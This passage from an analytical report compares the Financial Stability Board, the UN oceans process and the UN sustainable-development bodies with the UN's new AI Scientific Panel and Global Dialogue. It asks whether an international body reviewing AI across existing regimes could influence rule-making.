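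The FSB's main task is to look for risks and gaps in the rules across finance. Separate organisations write the international standards for banks, insurers, securities markets and accounting. The FSB reviews their work jointly with them, and they report to it while keeping their independence. Unlike a pure review body, the FSB can also develop a standard itself if a risk affects several sectors or falls outside all of them.

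The members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) come from 24 countries and territories and the EU. They include finance ministries, central banks and regulators, along with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and six standard-setting and central bank bodies, so the organisations under review help to write the findings. Central bank governors, heads of regulators and deputy finance ministers attend the Plenary, which makes the FSB's decisions by consensus. When they agree to a recommendation, many of them can start to carry it out at home.

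This source of influence differs from the one in the OSPAR case. Under the charter, members of the FSB's standing committees normally come from the Plenary, so they are senior officials more than technical specialists. Giesen and colleagues found committees of this kind mainly in financial regulation, and suggest that organisations without binding powers may appoint senior people to give their committees more weight.

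The FSB's predecessor shows how much membership matters. In 1999 the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, set up the Financial Stability Forum, which chose twelve existing standards for all countries to adopt. The countries that most needed to change their rules were not members, and according to *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board* (2016), this gave the Forum a legitimacy problem from the start. In 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 turned the Forum into the FSB and added countries such as Brazil, China and India.

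Members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) promise to implement international financial standards and to undergo peer reviews, in which officials from other countries examine their progress. Each review either covers one country or compares all members on one subject. In February 2024, a year after the collapse of Credit Suisse, an FSB peer review advised Switzerland to give its financial regulator more staff and stronger powers. The Swiss government proposed stronger powers that April, but it had been studying the collapse for months and might have done so without the review.

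Peer review is common elsewhere, so it probably doesn't explain the FSB's influence by itself. *Key Features of Selected Multilateral Review Processes*, from the Pew Center on Global Climate Change, compared four such systems. Neither the WTO's trade policy reviews nor the OECD's environmental policy reviews had a way to enforce their conclusions, and the OECD took eight or nine years to review all its members. Thorough reviews are also expensive. The IMF spent about half its operating budget monitoring its members' economies.

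### From a recommendation to a law

The FSB's clearest effect has been on the rules for the failure of very large banks. In the 2008 crisis, several governments rescued banks with public money because they feared that one bank's collapse would bring down others. Officials later wanted investors to bear the losses instead. That requires a bank to have enough shares and long-term debt for the authorities to write off or convert into new shares over a weekend.

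In 2013, G20 leaders asked the FSB to work out how much loss-absorbing funding would be enough. The FSB published a standard in November 2015 for the world's thirty or so most important banks. They would need loss-absorbing funds worth at least 16% of their risk-weighted assets (loans and investments adjusted for riskiness) from 2019, and 18% from 2022. G20 leaders endorsed the standard the month it was published.

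Governments then made the standard law. The US Federal Reserve issued a rule in December 2016 requiring 18% from the start. In 2019 the EU put the FSB's percentages into a binding regulation whose preamble cites the FSB's standard. One can trace the same numbers from a non-binding document into legislation, a kind of evidence that is missing for most review bodies.

Large countries would probably have adopted similar rules without the FSB. The EU had already passed a law in 2014 that required banks to hold such funds, though regulators set the amount for each bank separately, and American and British officials were also working on the problem. But it is hard to see how these countries would have arrived at the same minimum and roughly the same dates without a body like the FSB. A common minimum matters because each country worries about putting its own banks at a disadvantage.

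The standard was part of a wider set of FSB guidelines on how to close a failing financial institution without a public rescue. According to PostTrade 360's *FSB rounds up 2025 with latest resolution report*, most jurisdictions have now aligned their rules with the guidelines, although progress is uneven across banks, insurers and clearing houses.

This success is only partly relevant to an AI review body, because the FSB found a gap and also wrote a precise rule to fill it. If it had reported only that large banks held too little loss-absorbing debt, each government could have agreed and then set its own minimum.

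### A slowdown in financial reform

The FSB's influence is limited even among its own members. In 2025, at the request of South Africa's G20 presidency, it began reviewing how well members had carried out the reforms that followed the crisis. Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair, leads the review. The interim report of October 2025 covered large banks, derivatives, bank capital, crypto-assets and lending outside the banking system. The report found, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB issues letter and G20 implementation monitoring review interim report*, that members' implementation had not been fully complete, timely and consistent.

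In its annual report the following March, the FSB (2026) described a slowdown and said the next phase would look for the causes. The final report was due later in 2026. Two likely causes are that ministers feel less urgency as the crisis recedes and that countries wait for each other. In January 2025, for example, Britain postponed the last part of the Basel III bank capital rules to 2027 because it was unclear when the United States would adopt them.

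The FSB deserves credit for publishing this assessment of its own members. But those members include the world's most powerful financial authorities, and they had promised to implement the standards. If they fall behind, AI companies or ministries that had promised nothing would probably do no better.

### The FSB's work on AI

The FSB published its first report on AI in November 2017 and a second in November 2024, after banks had begun to use generative AI. The second report warned of cyberattacks and dependence on a few technology suppliers. It also warned that similar models could lead many firms to buy or sell at the same time, and that firms could not properly check the quality of some models and data.

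In October 2025 the FSB examined how authorities could measure these risks. Many authorities relied on occasional surveys and conversations with firms. They used different definitions of AI, which made their results hard to compare, and they often couldn't tell whether a bank could keep running if a particular AI service failed. The FSB encouraged them to improve their monitoring and offered to help standardise definitions. It also studied the supply chain for generative AI, from chips and cloud computing to the models themselves, because a bank may use several suppliers that all depend on the same company.

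In October 2026, the FSB published twelve practices, its first detailed advice to firms on adopting AI, just under two years after its second list of risks. That is fast for an international body, but AI agents went from experiments to widespread business use in about the same time.

It is too early to say whether any regulator will change a rule because of the practices. They are advice to firms, so the promise in the FSB's charter to implement international standards probably doesn't apply to them. Tracing their influence will also be difficult because other bodies are working on the same problems. International groups of securities regulators and insurance supervisors both published papers on AI in 2025. The EU passed a law in 2022 that gave its financial authorities oversight of critical technology suppliers, a year before the FSB published advice on managing such suppliers.

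### The UN's informal process on the oceans

Ocean governance is closer than financial governance to the situation an AI review body would face, because it is split among several organisations with different mandates. The International Maritime Organization regulates shipping, the International Seabed Authority oversees mining in international waters, and regional bodies manage fish stocks. The UN General Assembly can discuss all of this and adopts a long resolution on the oceans every year. In the 1990s, however, its members had little time to examine the details.

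In November 1999 the UN General Assembly created the Open-ended Informal Consultative Process on Oceans and the Law of the Sea, after a recommendation from the Commission on Sustainable Development. It meets for about a week each year, usually in early summer, and concentrates on one or two topics. Every UN member can attend, and scientists, UN agencies and campaign groups also take part.

The process suggests issues for the Assembly to consider in its annual review, especially where governments or agencies should work together better, but it cannot make decisions. In its early years, delegates also negotiated wording that the Assembly could use in its resolution. This gave the process modest agenda power, though the Assembly could ignore the suggestions. Since about 2010, meetings have generally ended with a summary by the co-chairs instead of negotiated wording.

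### From a debate to the high seas treaty

Almost two-thirds of the ocean lies beyond any country's jurisdiction. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea contains a general duty to protect the marine environment there, but it set up no system for creating protected areas. It also left unclear who should profit from the genes of deep-sea organisms, which companies can use to develop medicines and other products. The treaty that now covers these subjects passed through the oceans process at an early stage:

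| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2003 | The oceans process discusses vulnerable marine ecosystems, including those on the high seas |
| June 2004 | It takes up the biodiversity of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction |
| November 2004 | The General Assembly creates a working group on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction |
| 2006–2015 | The working group meets and eventually recommends a binding treaty |
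| June 2015 | The Assembly decides to develop one |
| 2018–2023 | A UN conference negotiates the text and adopts it in June 2023 |
| January 2026 | The treaty enters into force |

The best evidence of influence is that the Assembly created the working group only five months after the June 2004 meeting. The same governments took part in both, and the Assembly's resolution refers to the report of the June meeting. The process gave governments a week to find out how much they agreed and to hear from scientists, which the Assembly's own schedule would hardly have allowed.

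But pressure also came from elsewhere that year. Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a separate treaty, had been discussing deep-sea genetic resources since the mid-1990s. In February 2004 they called for urgent international action to protect marine life beyond national jurisdiction. The same month, more than a thousand scientists called for a halt on the high seas to bottom trawling, in which boats drag heavy nets across the seabed. In 2002, a world summit in Johannesburg had set a goal of creating networks of marine protected areas within ten years. The Assembly might well have set up a working group without the oceans process, though perhaps a year or two later.

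Events after 2004 depended more on bargaining. The EU mainly wanted protected areas, while developing countries wanted a share of the benefits from genetic resources. In 2011 they agreed to address both in one package, along with environmental impact assessments and help for poorer countries. This gave each side a reason to support a treaty, despite doubts from countries such as the United States and Japan. A second world summit, in Rio de Janeiro in 2012, then set a deadline for deciding whether to negotiate one.

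In 2007 the oceans process took up marine genetic resources, the most disputed part of this package. Delegates couldn't agree on any suggestions for the Assembly because they disagreed about which legal rules applied. They had no way to trade concessions on genetic resources for concessions on protected areas, as negotiators later did. This case is an exception to Giesen and colleagues' argument that narrow committees agree more easily. Where countries differ over who should profit, a broader agenda may help.

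Most of its topics did not lead to treaties either. Delegates discussed underwater noise in 2018, for instance, and there is still no treaty on it. The high seas treaty was adopted nineteen years after the 2004 meeting. Governments that wanted to manage the side effects of AI could not wait that long, because the technology they first discussed would be replaced several times before they adopted a treaty.

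### What weaker bodies lack

The FSB and the oceans process both report to bodies that expect their reports. The G20 often asks for the FSB's reports, and finance ministers discuss them at scheduled meetings. The General Assembly adopts an oceans resolution every year, so a proposal made in the summer can go into that winter's resolution. By contrast, when the WTO committee commented on other groups' negotiations, the negotiators had no duty to respond.

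Shared membership also helps, because officials don't have to persuade strangers. The WTO committee had this advantage too, so it isn't enough by itself. But the FSB's members are unusually senior, and many run the authorities that would carry out a recommendation.

In both cases, someone had the job of turning a finding into a rule. The FSB could draft the standard on bank failures itself. The Assembly could set up a working group and later a conference to write a treaty, which the oceans process could not do itself. A reviewer with neither option would depend on a government to take up its findings and draft the rule.

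Governments also have to want a result. Finance ministers had just paid for bank rescues when they gave the FSB its task, and both the EU and developing countries stood to gain from a high seas treaty. The recent slowdown in financial reform suggests that good access and senior members can't fully compensate when governments lose interest.

The first of these conditions would be especially hard for an AI review body to meet. Finance and the oceans each have a forum at or near the top that can receive a finding and start work on a rule. AI has no such forum, because the General Assembly cannot amend the rules of most of the regimes involved.

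## Do review bodies keep governments' attention? Sustainable development at the UN

The members of a forum that could act on a reviewer's findings also have to stay interested in them. Critics of a standing AI review body doubt that governments would keep paying attention, and suspect they would use its meetings as an excuse to put off decisions.

Since 1993 the UN has had two successive bodies to review sustainable development, which means meeting people's needs today without ruining the environment for later generations. Like AI, the subject involves almost every ministry.

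### The Commission on Sustainable Development

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments adopted Agenda 21, an action plan of forty chapters on subjects from farming to toxic waste, and called for a UN commission to follow it up. In *Commission on Sustainable Development*, Dodds (2013), who attended all the commission's meetings, describes it as a compromise. Britain and the United States in particular wanted no UN institution for sustainable development. Maurice Strong, who ran the summit, wanted something more ambitious, as did Norway and some developing countries.

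The commission had fifty-three member states, which other governments elected in rotation, and any UN member could attend its sessions. Its job was to review progress on Agenda 21 and recommend further steps to the UN's Economic and Social Council. It could not instruct a government or another UN body, and it had no money to give out.

Delegates met in New York for two or three weeks a year, and ministers joined them for part of the session. At first they worked through the chapters of Agenda 21. From 2004 they worked in two-year cycles, reviewing a group of subjects in the first year and negotiating recommendations on them in the second. In 2006 and 2007, for example, the subjects were energy, industrial development, air pollution and climate change.

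Governments sent in plenty of information. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, cites a count of 405 national reports on the commission's themes between 2004 and 2011. But governments used such different methods that nobody could compare countries directly, and without such comparisons a reviewer will struggle to say which countries are falling behind.

Most of the ministers who came were environment ministers. The Financial Stability Board's members can often carry out at home what they agree to abroad, but an environment minister who agreed to a recommendation on energy usually had to persuade the energy and finance ministries at home. Energy and finance ministers had little reason to attend, because the commission controlled nothing they needed.

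The negotiations also became less productive. Two of the four two-year cycles ended without an agreed text. In 2007 the European Union rejected the final draft because it lacked energy targets. In 2011 governments had settled much of the wording but disagreed over the rest, including a reference to people living under foreign occupation.

At a second Rio summit, in June 2012, governments decided to replace the commission. They later asked the Secretary-General what they could learn from it. The resulting report, the United Nations' *Lessons learned from the Commission on Sustainable Development* (2013), credits the commission with launching the UN Forum on Forests, among other things, and says that national reporting "mobilized relevant actors". IISD points out that the report doesn't specify who these actors were.

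The commission met every year from June 1993 until September 2013, according to Chasek's *Commission on Sustainable Development (CSD)*. IISD reported that participants at the last session asked for more flexibility and for better links between economic, social and environmental policy. The commission kept producing papers throughout those years, but its main weakness was that the officials with the most control over sustainable development rarely attended.

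Researchers who studied the Commission's first decade judged its performance from poor to middling. Kaasa (2007), in *The UN Commission on Sustainable Development*, noted that critics had called it ineffective from the start but concluded that it had achieved some results, including in monitoring.

### A higher rank and voluntary reviews

The new body, the High-level Political Forum, first met on 24 September 2013. Governments tried to solve the attendance problem by giving the forum a higher rank.

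| | Commission on Sustainable Development | High-level Political Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 53 elected states | Every UN member |
| Most senior regular meeting | Ministers, every year | Heads of state and government, normally every four years |
| National reports | Voluntary, on the themes of the cycle | Voluntary, on the Sustainable Development Goals, with questions from other participants |
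| Highest power | Recommend | Recommend |
| Authority over other UN bodies | None | None |

Since 2015 the Forum has reviewed progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 goals and 169 targets that governments mostly aim to reach by 2030. Its main tool is the voluntary national review, in which a government writes a report on its own progress, presents it in New York and takes questions from other countries and campaign groups.

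Twenty-two countries presented reviews in 2016, the first year. By mid-2025, all of the UN's 193 members except Haiti, Myanmar and the United States had presented at least one, for a total of roughly 400 reviews. This is an impressive record for a voluntary exercise, and it counts against the prediction that governments lose interest in review after the founding summit.

The reviews are less demanding than you would expect from the numbers. Each government chooses what to include in its review, no independent panel checks it, and the presentation and questions usually take half an hour or less. Delegates also negotiate the Forum's yearly declaration before most of the reviews, so if a review in July exposed a serious gap, it would be too late to affect that year's text.

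The broadest evidence on what the goals have changed comes from a 2022 assessment by sixty-one researchers of more than 3,000 studies published between 2016 and April 2021. They looked for changes in how people discuss policy, in laws and policies, and in institutions, such as a new government office.

They found mostly the first kind. Governments, companies and cities often referred to the goals, and some governments set up units to work on them. But governments tended to choose goals that matched what they already wanted to do, and there was little evidence that they had redirected much money. Paraguay's national development plan for 2030, for instance, dates from 2014, a year before the goals, and the government never merged the two.

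The researchers thought the Forum had helped governments learn from each other, but they found no robust evidence that this learning had steered governments towards major change, or that the Forum had made UN agencies work together better. They blamed a broad and unclear mandate, a lack of resources and conflicting national interests. An AI review body that covered every regime could easily have all three problems.

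Many of the underlying studies assumed that if a policy matched the goals and came after 2015, the goals had caused it. That assumption would tend to exaggerate the effects, which makes the modest findings more believable. But the researchers relied mainly on English-language journals, had little data on the poorest countries, and covered only the first five years or so. They also judged the goals as a whole rather than the review process alone, and even an excellent reviewer might have achieved little with non-binding goals.

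Later figures are no more encouraging. The UN's 2025 progress report found that about 35% of the targets it could measure were on track or making moderate progress, while 18% had gone backwards since 2015. These figures are weak evidence about the Forum's effect, because the pandemic, wars and debt also set countries back. But they show that progress can be poor even when nearly every country reports.

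The Forum has also lost the support of its most powerful member. In March 2025 the United States told the General Assembly that it rejected the goals. That July it voted against the Forum's declaration, which passed with more than 150 votes in favour. Most governments still take part, but the absence of the United States would matter far more for an AI review body, because so many of the leading AI companies are American.

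### How often organisations stagnate

Other international organisations also keep meeting without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, tried to measure how common this is. She studied seventy organisations that promote free trade among their members, using data from 1948 to 2013, and put each of them in one of three categories for each year:

- **Alive:** it held at least one meeting, and its members traded with each other at least as much as a standard economic model predicted from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them.
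- **Zombie:** it was still active, but its members traded less than the model predicted.
- **Dead:** a reference yearbook of international organisations listed it as inactive or left it out.

About 52% of the organisations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. These shares appear to count each organisation once for every year, and some organisations changed category over time. The Arab Maghreb Union, a group of North African countries, became a zombie in 1994 and returned to the alive category in 2013.

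Gray argues that organisations stay alive when they have capable staff who are free to act. Staff quality is hard to observe, so she used the attractiveness of the headquarters city as a proxy, measured by the extra pay that the US State Department gives its employees for living in difficult cities. Organisations in more attractive cities, and those whose staff had more independence, were more likely to be alive. The Caribbean Community is based in Georgetown, Guyana, where the supplement was 25% in 2007. Consultants found that the Community had trouble filling senior posts, although it had once attracted excellent people.

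Some of this correlation may run the other way, since governments might give more freedom to staff who are already doing well. Gray tried to reduce this problem by measuring the independence staff had in practice, rather than what the treaty promised, and by accounting for how closely members' interests matched. Her models still explained living organisations better than zombies.

The founders of an AI review body can learn from the study that survival proves little. It also suggests that they should care about where the staff will live and how much the staff may do without asking permission. But the 38% is not an estimate of the chance that an AI body would stagnate, because Gray's sample contains only trade organisations with their own offices and staff, whereas UN employees served the Commission on Sustainable Development. A review body also has no output as easy to measure as trade. Researchers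 who counted only meetings and reports would have judged the commission alive almost until it closed.

Gray (2026) has since made a similar point herself in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, where she warns that a busy organisation may have little effect and that a stagnant one may still be worth keeping. Her example is the organisation through which European governments coordinated American aid under the Marshall Plan after the Second World War. When the aid ran down in the 1950s, members kept meeting but agreed on less and less. Because they still had a forum, they could renegotiate its purpose, and in 1961 it became the OECD.

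An idle AI review body might be useful in the same way if a serious accident suddenly made governments want to cooperate, because reviving it would be quicker than creating a new one. The OECD is only one favourable case, though, and it inherited an organisation that had once handed out large sums of money.

Gray also advises reformers to find out whether an organisation lacks capable staff or whether its members don't want it to do anything. More money can solve only the first problem. The commission's breakdown in 2007 looks like the second, since governments had the papers and disagreed about energy targets. Raising the body's rank does not settle such a disagreement either.

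Governments sometimes close international organisations. Of the 561 they created after 1815, 218 no longer exist. *What Kills International Organizations?* covers the two centuries to 2016 and finds that outside shocks are a leading cause. The commission, by contrast, ended when its members chose to replace it.

### Whether review replaced action

Some governments may prefer a body that achieves nothing. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov makes this argument about the UN's work on forests in *Hostage to Norms* (2005). Governments had repeatedly failed to agree on a policy against deforestation. According to Dimitrov, they then created the UN Forum on Forests and deliberately gave it no power to make decisions. States feel obliged to take part in environmental cooperation, so walking away would have been embarrassing. Dimitrov calls such bodies "decoy" institutions, whose purpose is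 to prevent real rules.

In *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2019), Dimitrov counts the Commission on Sustainable Development as another example. He took part in twenty-one rounds of environmental negotiations over ten years and interviewed diplomats and observers. On the Ecopolitics Podcast, he said that states point to an empty body as proof that they have already acted, which weakens public pressure for more.

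The Forum on Forests is thus a success in the Secretary-General's report and a decoy in Dimitrov's work. Both could be partly right, since the commission did help to create it and it has no binding powers. But a body can be weak without having delayed anything. To show that review replaced action, one would want to find some of the following:

1. Enough governments were ready to take a stronger step, and they dropped it when the review body was set up.
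2. Governments that opposed the step used the body's unfinished work as a reason to wait.
3. Governments acted more slowly on the subjects it reviewed than on similar subjects elsewhere.
4. They began to act once it closed.

The forest talks are the best evidence for the charge. In 1992 governments could not agree to negotiate a forest treaty, so they adopted non-binding principles. The commission set up a temporary panel on forests in 1995, and a second temporary body followed. When governments created the Forum in 2000, they promised to consider within five years whether to develop a legal framework. They adopted another non-binding text in 2007, and in 2015 they extended the Forum's life to 2030 without agreeing on a treaty. This fits the second sign fairly well, because each new round of talks gave governments a respectable reason to postpone the decision.

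The first sign is missing. Canada and others wanted a treaty, but the United States, Brazil and other important forest countries opposed one, and they would probably have done so without the Forum. The Forum also did not stop governments from acting elsewhere. The United States banned trade in illegally logged timber in 2008, and similar EU rules applied from 2013.

The evidence suggests that the commission did not delay action on energy. In January 2009, less than two years after the commission failed to agree on the subject, 75 countries signed the founding treaty of the International Renewable Energy Agency. German campaigners had wanted such an agency since about 1990, so the commission's failure was not the main cause. But governments that wanted to act evidently didn't think the commission had made it unnecessary.

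Similarly, the commission discussed chemicals for years, and governments adopted binding treaties on trade in hazardous chemicals in 1998 and on long-lasting pollutants in 2001. The fourth sign does not support the critics. Governments adopted both the goals and the Paris climate agreement in 2015, two years after the commission closed, but the climate talks had their own treaty and timetable, and governments had agreed to draft the goals at the same summit where they decided to replace the commission.

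The general claim that review causes delay is therefore weak. Governments seem to have used review as an excuse for inaction mainly where powerful countries already opposed a rule. Diplomats may also have had better uses for the time they spent on the commission, but nobody can say what they would have done instead.

The forest case still suggests testing AI proposals by whether governments could consider binding rules before the review body had reported. If the founding text made them wait, opponents could keep asking for another report. This would be much harder if the body's mandate left governments free to negotiate elsewhere in the meantime.

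### New participants and new subjects

Defenders of the commission say that it let in people whom diplomats used to keep at a distance, and that it raised subjects no other forum covered. Most don't claim that it changed many laws.

Agenda 21 recognised nine "major groups", including women, Indigenous peoples, trade unions, farmers, scientists and business. From the late 1990s the commission held formal dialogues in which these groups could question governments and each other. IISD reported that participants at the final session unanimously considered this approach one of the commission's main contributions, and also praised its ability to set the agenda on sustainable development. People who attend a forum for years are likely to think well of it, but the dialogues did give the groups access to governments, and the High-level Political Forum kept the major groups.

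The commission's record on new subjects is easier to check. Agenda 21 had no chapter on energy, but the commission gave governments a place to discuss it in 2001. In 1999 it recommended the yearly UN oceans process, which later helped to start work on the high seas treaty. The commission could not put the oceans on the Assembly's agenda, but its members also sat in the Assembly and could take the recommendation there themselves.

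New participants did not necessarily gain influence over policy at home. The 2022 assessment found that campaign groups in several countries used the goals to hold their governments to account, which would have been difficult without an agreed text to quote. But in Paraguay, the government worked on the goals mostly with agricultural companies and gave campaign groups no meaningful way to take part.

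## Do the UN's AI panel and dialogue already do this work?

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss AI policy. Their subjects include health, jobs, security and human rights, so they overlap a good deal with the proposed review body.

But they do not yet do that body's work. The panel assesses AI and its effects, and the meeting lets governments compare policies. Neither is responsible for checking whether the rules for aviation, banking or medicine can handle AI, or for following up with the organisations in charge of them.

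### What the General Assembly created

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025) sets the tasks of both bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They summarise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They publish one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add thematic briefs on narrower subjects when they think it necessary.

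The Panel presents its annual report at the yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel's co-chairs can also discuss their work with the General Assembly up to twice a year. This gives the Panel a guaranteed audience, which the WTO's environment committee lacked when it commented on other groups' negotiations. But the audience is mostly diplomats, who do not write aviation standards or bank rules.

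*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, had recommended more frequent publication, with regular reports from each working group as well as the annual one. Governments required only the annual report, which is still a much faster schedule than that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

The Global Dialogue is open to governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. It meets for up to two days alongside another UN meeting, alternating between Geneva and New York. The resolution lists seven subjects for it, including safety, human rights, open-source AI, and poorer countries' lack of skills and computing power. The subject that comes closest to a review body's work is whether different approaches to AI governance are compatible, although it concerns rules about AI more than older rules that AI has put under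 strain.

Each Dialogue ends with a summary by its two co-chairs. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, will also hold consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. The results will go to a review of the Global Digital Compact later that year, where the General Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue.

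The resolution limits both the Panel and the Dialogue to the "non-military domain". In a June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), this limit applied only to the resolution itself. By July, negotiators had extended it in the next draft to everything the two bodies do.

The limit matters most for biological weapons. The Panel considers the malicious use of chemistry and biology outside its mandate where it concerns the military domain. It can study whether AI might help a terrorist group make a weapon, but probably not whether AI might help an army do so. Since the Biological Weapons Convention is mainly an agreement between governments, the Panel could examine only part of how AI affects it.

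### Who sits on the Panel

More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, and the Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a list of forty to the General Assembly. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, none could work for the UN, and all had to disclose conflicts of interest. The list included two Americans and two Chinese. The members later elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, as co-chairs.

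The General Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

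According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The UN's account of the meeting includes no reasons from Paraguay or Tunisia.

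The American objection is a problem for the argument that governments will accept a body if it is weak enough. The Panel cannot regulate or recommend regulation, but the United States still opposed it. A new body with a mandate to examine every regime would probably meet the same objection, especially if it belonged to the UN.

### What the Panel found about existing rules

The Panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. In it, the Panel warns that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Policymakers therefore face an "evidence dilemma". They can act now on weak evidence, or wait for better evidence and perhaps find it is too late.

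The Panel counts more than forty types of governance instrument, including laws, codes of ethics, technical standards and voluntary promises by AI companies. It describes them as fragmented and concentrated at the company level, and says their real-world effects are rarely measured. Some have no way of measuring anything, and others measure only inputs, such as money or training, and not results.

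UN News (2026) summarised this as more than forty "frameworks" that people rarely test. The number of untested rules is probably far higher, because more than a hundred technical standards deal with AI, and standards are only one type of instrument.

This finding supports the case for a review body, because somebody ought to know which rules work. But the Panel does not provide that review. It lists the effectiveness of governance instruments among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Its governance chapter names AI summits, standards organisations, the OECD and a network of AI safety institutes as places where people discuss frontier AI. It does not mention the organisations in charge of aviation, finance, health or labour.

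The Panel's work on jobs shows what a regime review would add. The Panel compares Danish data that show almost no effect with an American study in which employment fell by roughly 15% in relative terms among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. It concludes that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. A labour official would want to know which institutions explain the difference, and whether international labour standards encourage them. To find out, lawyers and labour economists would have to go through the standards one by one.

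Health is similar. The Panel reports that machine translation from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". It advises against using AI in such high-stakes settings until someone has adapted and tested it for the local language. The Panel has no duty to take this clear warning about a side-effect of AI to the World Health Organization, which would not have to answer it.

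The Panel's thematic briefs may come closer to regime review. The Panel plans one on AI governance instruments and how to evaluate them, and it has suggested others on particular sectors, such as financial markets and the courts. A brief on financial markets could examine whether the Financial Stability Board's practices cover the main risks. But the ban on prescriptive advice would make it awkward for the Panel to say how the Board should improve those practices.

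### The Geneva dialogue and its follow-up

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Participants had sent in more than 1,500 written submissions over six months, as the United Nations (2026) announced beforehand. The programme had four themes:

- the opportunities and implications of AI;
- the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't;
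- safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
- human rights.

These broad themes make sense for a first meeting that every government could attend, but two days gave participants little time to examine the rules of any one field. An aviation regulator worried about opaque software would have found a session on trustworthy AI, but most of the discussion would probably have been about other topics.

In their summary, published in September, the co-chairs noted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Such a summary does not commit governments to anything, and it is weaker than the wording that delegates once negotiated in the UN's oceans process.

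By mid-November, the follow-up was mainly preparation for the next round. The President of the General Assembly had appointed Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair the second Dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, and the Panel had begun to publish thematic briefs. No sector organisation is widely known to have changed a rule because of the Panel's report or the Dialogue. The Financial Stability Board published its practices on AI later, but it had drafted them before the Panel's report appeared.

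Four months is too short to expect new rules. A more serious concern is that nothing in the resolution makes a response likely later. The General Assembly encourages UN agencies to take the two bodies' work into account when helping countries build AI skills and capacity, but it does not ask the agencies to reconsider their own rules.

### The survey by UN staff

The UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, rather than the panel or the dialogue, came closest to a review across regimes. ITU and UNESCO lead the group, which consists of staff from many UN organisations. Its 2024 white paper surveyed the UN's institutions and the international instruments that could apply to AI. These instruments include some that deal with AI directly, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and older ones that apply only indirectly, such as human rights agreements.

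The group thus started from the rules, as a review body would, and its members know their own organisations well. But a survey can show that an instrument applies to AI without showing that anyone uses it or that it works. Two years later, the Panel complained that few instruments measure their effects, which suggests that both questions were still open.

UN staff may also hesitate to report that their own organisation's rules are failing. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the rivalry between UN agencies in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He says that as donations shrink, agencies fight over mandates, lobby governments and sometimes give advice that serves their own interests. Such an agency has good reason to leave a gap in the rules out of its reports, or to present it as an argument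 for a larger budget.

The Financial Stability Board, which is outside the UN system, would need a separate arrangement in any case.

The resolution asks the Secretary-General to use the working group's expertise to support the Panel. According to Oweke, governments preferred this to putting the UN's digital office in charge. But that office coordinates the Panel's secretariat, with staff from ITU and UNESCO. The UN officials who served as rapporteurs for the preliminary report came from five organisations or departments, including those for industrial development, human rights and peacekeeping. None came from the bodies responsible for health, aviation or labour. The Panel may consult outside experts informally, so it could have heard from these bodies that way, but it has no regular channel to the people who write the rules in those fields.

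### What the three bodies leave undone

The table places each body on the order of powers set out earlier. It also covers three tasks that a review body would need to do or persuade someone else to do.

| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue | Inter-Agency Working Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Forty independent experts | Governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups | UN staff |
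| Highest power | Publish findings | Discuss; governments may in effect recommend priorities in 2027 | Probably recommend, within the UN system |
| Review of named regimes | Possible in a thematic brief, but not required | Not required | One survey, in 2024 |
| Referral of findings to the body in charge | Only to the Dialogue and the General Assembly | To the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact | Informal, through members' own organisations |
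| Follow-up on whether anyone acted | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The gap in the last two rows is larger than the one in the third. Nothing in the Panel's mandate prevents it from writing a brief on AI in aviation. But it would present the brief to diplomats in New York, not to the aviation officials in Montreal who could use it, and no one would have to report a year later on what had changed.

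A separate review body without agenda power would be better than the Panel only if its founders gave it these tasks. If it instead published reports on AI in general and presented them to the General Assembly, it would duplicate the Panel's work with fewer famous scientists.

### Whether to give the Panel more time

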